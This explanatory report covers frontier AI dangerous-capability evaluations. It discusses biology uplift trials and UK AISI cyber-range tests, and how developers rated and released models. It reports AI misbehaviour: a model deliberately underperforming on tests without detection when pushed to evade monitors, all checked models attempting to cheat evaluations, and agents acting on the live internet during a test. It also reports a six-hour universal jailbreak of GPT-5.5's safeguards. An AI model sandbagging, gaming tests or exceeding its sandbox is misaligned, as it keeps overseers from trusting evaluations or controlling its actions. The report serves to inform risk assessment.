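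To correct for this, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. That raised Rosalind's score to 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as indicating High capability. This correction is generous, but Rosalind would have reached 80% with about a quarter of the extra credit. With the same correction, Rosalind passed the High thresholds on three of OpenAI's four tests. OpenAI cautions that these tests cover specific abilities and do not fully measure whether a model could help cause biological harm.

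The wording also changed in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026). thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the card's conclusion that both models "meet" the High threshold, whereas the earlier cards had said only that OpenAI was treating its models as High. The new wording may reflect a firmer finding or just simpler phrasing, since the same sentence also covers the models' Critical rating in cyber. It doesn't seem to reflect a sudden improvement, because thezvi notes that scores slipped slightly on the High-level biological tests and made small net progress on the Critical-level ones.

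The blogger doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating in biology but is not confident, partly because the models might be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some basis for this worry. It reports that when OpenAI pushed the previous model to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without detection.

### A real change or shared caution

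The three developers' agreement in 2025 is some evidence that the models had really changed. Each company used its own experts to test its own model against its own threshold. All three found that their models helped substantially with some steps but had serious errors or gaps in others. Developers also have commercial reasons to avoid such a rating, because it brings extra safeguards and blocks some legitimate scientists.

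But the three decisions were not fully independent. OpenAI and Google used virology questions from SecureBio and protocol questions from FutureHouse, so a flaw in those tests would have affected both companies. All three companies were prepared to apply safeguards when they could not rule out the capability. Anthropic and OpenAI had already said that they expected to need stronger protections soon. Once Anthropic had acted, its rivals would have found it harder to explain why a comparable model needed less protection. Anterola and colleagues call the convergence of the companies' lower thresholds "only textual", since the companies agree on vague phrases but not on a measurement.

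The best explanation is that the models had improved enough to pass many of the tests that developers had used to rule out danger. That justified the safeguards, but it did not show that a novice could now build a weapon. Of the three developers, only Google has announced that further study settled its original doubt, and it concluded that its model was below the threshold.

OpenAI's rating has also become less informative over time. ChatGPT agent and GPT-6.2 Astra are both rated High, although the later model is far more capable. The next level up requires help with new threats or full automation, so a model could become much more useful to a novice without its rating changing. The 2026 scores make it more likely that the models now meet the definition of High, but these scores still come from written questions, and a novice who gets every answer from a model would still have to do the laboratory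 work.

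## What laboratory trials and government tests show about biological help

The developers based their 2025 decisions almost entirely on written tests and expert opinion. That summer, Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a randomized trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

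The trial is a good check on the developers' concerns because it used some of the models that had worried them. Participants could use Claude Opus 4, the first ASL-3 model, and OpenAI's o3, which ChatGPT agent only slightly outperformed. Both ran without their safety classifiers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board but no authority over the design.

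### The Active Site trial

Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They were therefore similar to the people with "basic technical backgrounds" in Anthropic's threshold. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

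Participants then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and the scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Three core tasks modeled the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence: keeping human cells growing, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. To make the work safer, the virus was one that cannot replicate by itself.

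Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
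| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although the one for cell culture came close. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. This result deserves less weight than the main one because it leaves out people who quit and was one of several comparisons.

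Other results suggested modest help. People with AI finished the cell culture task about six days earlier. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, the exception being the final step of molecular cloning.

### How large an effect the trial can rule out

The AI group's completion rate for the core sequence was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group's rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's.

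The low completion rate caused this uncertainty. A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of novices would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. The tasks were much harder than they expected, so the main comparison depended almost entirely on nine of the 153 participants.

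The researchers calculate that, at the success rate they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised completion to about 17%. With five finishers in the control group, roughly 13 of the 77 people with AI would have had to finish for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

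The researchers also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. Using this model, they estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (Both intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence.) They turned to this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they registered in advance.

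A ratio of 1 would mean no effect, and 1 lies well inside the interval. But if 12% of novices can do a task without AI, as in virus production, the interval implies that between 9% and 31% could do it with AI, with a central estimate of 17%. A rise to 31% would matter a great deal for misuse risk. Under the model, the probability of at least some benefit was 85.5%. AI probably helped a little, though it may not have helped at all, and a fivefold effect on a typical task is very unlikely.

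That was less than most specialists had expected. Before the results came out, experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) predicted that 12% would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat afterwards. A larger effect would have raised their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

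The result fits the developers' 2025 statements that they could not rule out the capability, but it fits less well with the impression their written tests gave. In Anthropic's planning trial, people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without it. Plan scores and laboratory success rates are different measures, but the laboratory trial gives little reason to think that an advantage of that size carries over to laboratory work.

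### Why written tests show larger gains

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test contains questions about how to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts who took parts of it averaged 22%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. METR notes that o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. For that reason, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer tested its own model, describes the test as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Scores from different reports may not be comparable. The newspaper reports that the test has 322 questions, while the developer counts 279 and used only the 107 that need no images.

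Novices also do much better on written tests when they have AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline.

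Yet the models often did better alone than with a novice. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, about half of what the latest models score unaided. Some of that gap may exist because the novices used older models, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that the novices also didn't use those models as well as they could have.

The most extensive government evidence is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in December 2025 after two years of testing. It covers models released up to October 2025. On open-ended biology questions, people with PhDs averaged 38% and the best models scored up to about 61% (60% higher in relative terms). On troubleshooting questions, experts averaged 44% and the best models scored about 83% (almost 90% higher). Other language models graded these answers, and the institute says it is still checking how reliable such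 grading is.

A novice who runs into a problem in the lab is more likely to send a photograph than a precise technical question. AISI therefore wrote questions that combine images with text a novice might type, such as a request for help with a contaminated sample. Models did far worse than experts on these questions until mid-2025, when they outperformed the experts for the first time. This affects how to interpret the Active Site trial, whose participants used models from that time.

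AISI also asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible one, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. The success rates differed by a smaller factor. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times as high. That is still a large effect, and the interval rules out the possibility of no effect. Feasibility here mostly means a score on a 10-point rubric, although the institute tested some of the protocols in a laboratory to check the rubric.

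The institute's one claim about novices doing practical work is harder to use. It reports that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It doesn't report the number of participants or a comparison group. More than half of Active Site's control group succeeded at cell culture without AI, so success with a model does not show that the model was the reason. The amount of AI use also did not predict success at cell culture in that trial.

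AISI cautions that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give. The written results show that models have the knowledge and can turn much of it into a usable plan. The Active Site trial is much better evidence of whether a novice can act on that plan.

### Where the novices went wrong

One explanation for the gap is that experts write the test questions. A question in precise technical language already contains much of what a novice would not know to ask. An expert can also spot and reject a bad answer. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models often gave quick, plausible answers that were wrong.

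Participants also made limited use of the AI models available to them. Four in ten people with AI never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, people using the models lost confidence in them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that some techniques are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text, and that novices may need more than the four hours of training they received in using AI.

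A later analysis attributes more of the failure to the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from SecureBio and the research organization RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. They focused on molecular cloning, the one task where the AI group did worse. Before starting the bench work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, a computational problem that a language model should be good at.

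Practical skill may have been a smaller obstacle than the original data suggested. In those data, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials had asked for the correct ones, but only 12 of the 56 (21%) completed the task. Many had requested several items and then used the wrong ones. The reanalysts counted only 29 people who had both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29).

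The higher figure probably overstates the novices' ability somewhat, since those who chose correctly may have been more capable to begin with. Even so, if bad advice caused many of the failures, better models could prevent them even if novices' manual skills didn't improve. The control group's 18% success rate also shows how little the models of 2025 contributed to this task, including the part that required no laboratory work.

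### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People who doubt that AI can help much with biological weapons often point to tacit knowledge, or unwritten laboratory skill. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and failing repeatedly under supervision. She reports that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get basic liquid handling right, and that biological materials are so fragile that small errors ruin them. Instructions have been published for decades, so if the main obstacle is carrying them out, AI that finds them faster would help less than it seems to.

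Writing for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which American universities taught to many of the roughly 131,500 people who earned degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

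The Active Site trial supports SecureBio's view on basic technique. About 80% of the novices passed the liquid-handling test without a teacher, although so many failed at first that the researchers relaxed the requirement for moving on to the next tasks. More than half of the novices without AI kept cells alive to the required standard, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor.

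The later tasks are harder to interpret. Few people in either group produced enough virus, as Olvera's argument would predict. But participants could not attempt that task until they had succeeded at cell culture, and they had only eight weeks for all the tasks. In molecular cloning, many failed before practical skill mattered. So the trial shows that making a virus is hard for novices, but not how much of the difficulty comes from a lack of tacit knowledge.

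Knowing which skills a real weapon requires would settle the matter, but Jia and colleagues' claim about the simplest route is difficult to check in public because spelling out that route would help attackers. The trial doesn't show which skills are required either. Its participants had a working laboratory and a list of available materials, while a real attacker would have to obtain both. They also worked on separate tasks rather than completing one project from start to finish.

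Many people already have basic laboratory skills, and almost none of them attack anyone. David Manheim, a risk researcher, told Transformer for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people have no wish to commit terrorism. The few who do rarely have deep biological expertise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will give these people the expertise they lack. On that view, even a modest uplift matters if it reaches them, and a trial of ordinary students measures how much a model helps but not how many people would use the help to do harm.

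### How much the result applies to 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models from 2026. Participants in the Active Site trial worked mostly with models released by June 2025. GPT-5 became available in August, with about two weeks of the trial left, and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in the final week. Later models differ in their knowledge and in how well they work through long tasks, so the trial's estimate of 1.42 is only a starting point for estimating how much 2026 models help novices.

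Some evidence suggests that the help has improved. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that misled participants. They also found that the older models handled poorly written requests much less well. Novices write many such requests, so handling them better could help novices more than a further rise in test scores.

Newer tests suggest that the models still have serious weaknesses. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) tested whether models could plan complete molecular cloning experiments. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the planning tasks and had not solved 14 of the 50 after ten attempts at each. Its failed plans usually looked complete and well reasoned, but had errors that only someone who already understood the experiment would notice, so a novice would probably miss them. This is compatible with Rodriguez and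 colleagues' finding, because Active Site had simplified its cloning task, and a model could now get that task right and still fail at harder ones.

AI agents are also weak at choosing what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to decide on the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers based on what the laboratory had decided. The agents interpreted earlier results well but rarely picked the right next step. One-sentence hints improved their answers, which suggests that they often had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it. A novice, unlike an expert, usually could not supply such a hint. The test was small, came from a company working in the field, and concerned drug discovery and genomics rather than weapons.

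These results make it likely that a trial with current models would find more help than the 2025 trial did, especially in planning, but they don't show how much more. The 2025 trial may also have understated the help available at the time, because users get better at working with a model over months and other companies build tools around it. METR raises both points but says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. Novices are only part of the concern. AI might also help expert teams design new weapons, which is the danger behind Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. A trial of this would be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define.

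Nobody has repeated the trial, more for lack of skilled organizers than for lack of money. It took four people more than a year of dedicated work and cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one widely used set of biology questions. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab could be a good place for further trials. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it may get most of its money from companies whose models it would need to judge.

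Even a well-funded program of trials would struggle to keep up with new models. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and six months passed between its last session and publication. METR proposes running trials about twice a year, with quicker written tests in between that are checked against the latest trial. Developers would build their safeguards before a trial showed they were needed.

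This schedule depends on the low-stakes window. If a trial shows that a released model helps novices more than expected, its developer can tighten the filters. A few months of extra risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. METR acknowledges that the plan fails when a developer cannot withdraw a release, or when too much could go wrong before the next trial's results are available.

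## Claude Mythos Preview in the UK government's cyber tests

Cyber testers can let a model attempt a whole attack on a simulated company network, whereas biology testers have to stop short of the dangerous act, so even a very high score in biology leaves open whether anyone could carry it out. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published that month, reports that it was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company from start to finish.

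### How the institute measures hacking ability

AISI tracks progress with a cyber time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate. The tasks are self-contained hacking problems in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden string of characters. The length of each task is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. To calculate the horizon, AISI fits a curve to a model's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time.

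Each attempt is limited to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes by this method, meaning it would solve 80% of problems that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble those in the suite.

These problems test skills one at a time, whereas a real intrusion requires an attacker to chain dozens of steps across many machines. To test this, AISI built cyber ranges. The best known, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines, and the model starts with access to it. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model has to steal data from a protected internal database by exploring the network, taking credentials and moving from machine to machine. The attack has 32 steps,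 which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model solves the range only if it reaches the end, but AISI also records how far each attempt went. The second range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery.

On the ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit for the time horizon.

### From half an attack to a whole one

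In the April tests, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" and finished all of them in three of its ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", but it got stuck in the ordinary office network that an attacker has to cross first, so the test gave little information about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

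A month later, AISI reported results for a later version of Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that Anthropic gave its partners this same version.

| Model | Reported | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | Average of 16 of 32 steps | Not solved |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved |
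| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |

The rise from three successes to six could be chance, because each count comes from only ten attempts. The count for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also changed a little from the two successes that Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* gives for its first test. But one clean success is enough to show that a model can complete the attack, and no model had completed "Cooling Tower" before the newer Mythos Preview. AISI concluded that a big jump in ability does not always come with a new product name. A government that tests a model only once, when it is announced, could miss such a jump.

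Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the separate hacking problems. Yellow reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert-level problems and Mythos Preview 68.6%, but AISI's own April figure for Mythos Preview was 73%, so these results don't show which model is better at them. Before April 2025, no model could complete any expert-level task.

### How fast the horizon is growing

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when models trained to reason at length first appeared. At the earlier rate, the horizon would grow nearly threefold in a year; at the revised rate, it would grow almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI did not claim a new, faster trend from two models, and said it was unclear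 whether they were an isolated break.

The 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out one model at a time, so it does not depend on any single model. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's data on software engineering, a broader but related skill.

The exact horizon of the newest models is much less certain, because they can solve even the longest tasks in the suite. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt within the limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted it.

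The token limit hides still more. AISI keeps it low so that it can compare new models with old ones, but long tasks need more tokens than short ones, so a low limit cuts off the hardest attempts first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed "The Last Ones" with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. When AISI raised the limit on the separate problems from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the estimated horizon of the best models went from roughly two hours to 14. (The higher figure is longer than any task in the suite as AISI described it in May, so it is partly an extrapolation.)

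Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so progress looks faster at a higher budget. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. As an illustration only, applying that increase to the 4.7-month estimate would give a doubling time of about three months. Newer models still do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Which trend to plan around depends on how much an attacker would be willing to spend, and the low-budget figure is the wrong one for a well-funded attacker.

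### A harder range that lasted one test

AISI spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted weaknesses in the earlier ranges for the model to find, but Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

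Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 successes out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, excluding one GPT-6 Astra run lost to an infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These results are much less likely to be due to luck than three successes in ten.

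The models had to take administrative control of the company's research systems, and AISI gave them no hints. They formed and tested hypotheses about the defenses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

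The result is less impressive than it first looks because a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models still had no login details, but they started further inside the network than AISI had intended. The test is therefore good evidence of what they can do once inside a network, but not of whether they could have broken in. AISI plans to test both starting positions separately in the next version.

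Models might also pass a range by cheating, for example by attacking the test software. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI reads the records of its published evaluations by hand and knows of no result that cheating has inflated. It also ran "Zero Energy" with the internet switched off, after finding in July that agents had acted on the live internet during another of its cyber tests.

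AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The institute has early access to models and some of the best testers in any government, but it badly misjudged the next few months. Plans for regulating AI that rely on timely warnings from testers should account for that.

### What the ranges leave out

In the April and May tests, the test networks had no security staff or defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. It did not conclude whether the model could also attack well-defended networks.

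"Zero Energy" closes some of this gap with automated protection on its machines, a dedicated workstation for administrators and encrypted or signed internal traffic. But it still has no team to watch for intruders or respond to them. AISI also had to turn off some Windows security features that did not work in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. The network is small and entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organizations now rely on cloud services.

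The absence of defenders matters a great deal because GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took more than 15 hours. A competent security team would have had that time to notice and stop the attack. Whether it would have done so depends on how detectable the model's activity is, which AISI did not measure. Peter Haigh, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organizations on cyber defense, made the same point more cautiously. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that the results do not prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today" and are not evidence that it could evade a capable security team.

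Haigh rightly did not find this very comforting, because many real networks are less secure than the simulated one. He considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. The tests therefore don't establish whether the models could breach a bank with a round-the-clock security team, but the results are rather worrying for a small company with nobody on duty at night.

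The results could also understate what the models can do, since a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human steering the model might improve them. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that its findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which may be the more common case.

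### Two developers, two kinds of release

In spring 2026, two companies had models with about the same measured ability to attack a network, but they decided differently about who should have access to them.

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Airbus Protect (2026) says that only a small group of defensive partners received it, under a program called Project Glasswing. The program was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool, and Epoch AI puts Anthropic's commitment to it at more than $100 million. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, the US National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had access when CISA, the agency that helps protect American civilian networks, did not.

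OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone and relied on safeguards to stop people from using it for attacks. By 13 May, five weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Schneier on Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) had pointed out that a comparable model was already generally available. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start, but OpenAI's release ended much of it within weeks.

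AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards as well as its abilities. AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including ones where the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying whether the final version worked.

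The public record on GPT-5.5 contains a demonstrated failure and a repair that the institute could not confirm. The repair may have worked, but outsiders had only OpenAI's word for it, on the one point that separated OpenAI's public release from Anthropic's restricted one.

Six hours is in line with earlier results. In December 2025, DSIT's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that AISI needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, up from minutes one model generation earlier, a roughly 40-fold improvement. It also reported that AISI could still get around the safeguards of every system it had tested. The improvement may not last. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which may reduce the expert time future attackers need.

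People who think the alarm about Mythos Preview was exaggerated have a reasonable argument. Epoch AI reports their point that no cyber catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. This is evidence against the most dramatic predictions, but it has several possible explanations. OpenAI's safeguards may have worked, criminals may have been slow to adopt the model, or the tests may exaggerate what a model can do against live targets. These explanations would look the same from outside for the first few months, and only the last would mean that the capability was less dangerous than it seemed.

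### When safeguards are what keeps the stakes low

When Claude Opus 4.6 was among the best models, someone who got around its filters could use it to attack a weakly defended network, but on average it stalled halfway through. A jailbroken GPT-5.5 would sometimes complete the attack. The models' limited abilities used to keep the damage small even if every safeguard failed. By the spring of 2026, that was no longer true for poorly protected networks, so limiting the damage depended on the safeguards.

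A developer's reassurance therefore now rests on safeguards rather than on its models being too weak to worry about, as OpenAI's reply to "Zero Energy" shows. According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter protections against high-risk cyber help. OpenAI also requires extra vetting for broader access. AISI agrees that its results, obtained with the cyber safeguards disabled, do not describe the public product. The important question is then how hard those safeguards are to defeat, which the "Zero Energy" result does not measure.

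That number is also harder to keep current than a capability score. An ability that a model shows in a test does not go away, but each update can weaken or strengthen a filter, so a check of last month's version is weak evidence about this month's. A retest is easily missed, as in the GPT-5.5 case, where the testers found a hole, the developer changed the system, and a technical problem left the change unchecked. A regulator that wanted to rely on safeguards would have to require a retest after every significant change, and would need the power to delay a release until the retest was done.

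An attacker who gets past the filters still faces barriers that make misuse harder and slower. They need a way into the target, and someone there or at the developer may notice the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution used 73 million tokens, which is a lot of suspicious activity for a monitoring system to detect, although a careful attacker could spread it over several accounts.

A developer can also withdraw a model. Anthropic's public model Claude Fable 5 was suspended for about 18 days in June 2026, and the US government was involved. Suspension is a much stronger remedy than patching a filter because it stops all use of the model, but that includes harmless use, so nobody will want to do it often. It also does nothing about attacks that people have already carried out with the model.

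Suspension would not work on an openly released model. In the summer of 2026, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. Once an open model can do what GPT-5.5 did on "The Last Ones", the stakes will depend on how well people protect their networks.

The NCSC is already advising organizations on that basis to fix known flaws within hours instead of days, take systems offline if nobody can monitor or update them, and practice recovering from an attack. Haigh admits that none of this advice is new. He also tells organizations to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, so some companies now need to redo work they finished less than a year ago.

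## GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the most severe rating in its safety framework three months before AISI reported that the model had solved "Zero Energy". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, states that Astra meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, a rating no earlier OpenAI model had received. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, which its framework allows if the company judges the safeguards to be good enough.

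### What High and Critical require

Both cyber levels refer to zero-days, which are flaws that a software maker doesn't yet know about, and to exploits, which are working ways to use a flaw. A model can reach either level by one of two routes. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* gives the wording for High, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives it for Critical. In substance, they require:

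| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws | Working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems | Working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical systems, with no human involved |
| Carrying out attacks | Meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites | Planning and completing a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal |
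| When safeguards are due | Before release | During development and before release |

A High model may still need a skilled person to run the attack, while a Critical model can work alone. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many" or how strong a defense must be to count as "hardened", so its staff have to use judgment, as they do with the biological thresholds.

A Critical model requires safeguards during development because it could do damage without a malicious user. An agent that oversteps its task in training could attack a real system before the model is known outside the company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work on monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. For Astra, the new controls included isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection for the weights,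 and monitors that read the model's reasoning and interrupt risky activity.

These controls can only start once someone notices the capability. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests run over the previous few days that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls, so some of that work must have been going on without them. Bova and colleagues describe this kind of detection delay. Here it happened inside the company, where a Critical model is already supposed to have safeguards.

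### From a precaution to a finding

Before its first High rating in cyber, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model might reach that level. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High, which the model's system card describes as a precaution. Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed at High. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and on 1 September it announced that Astra had reached that threshold.

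To say that a model meets a threshold, a developer needs to have seen the model do something that fits the definition. Saying only that the threshold can't be ruled out doesn't require such evidence, and is also easier to take back. Google could withdraw its doubt about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think without retracting any finding, but to withdraw the Critical rating, OpenAI would have to explain why the model's working exploits didn't justify it.

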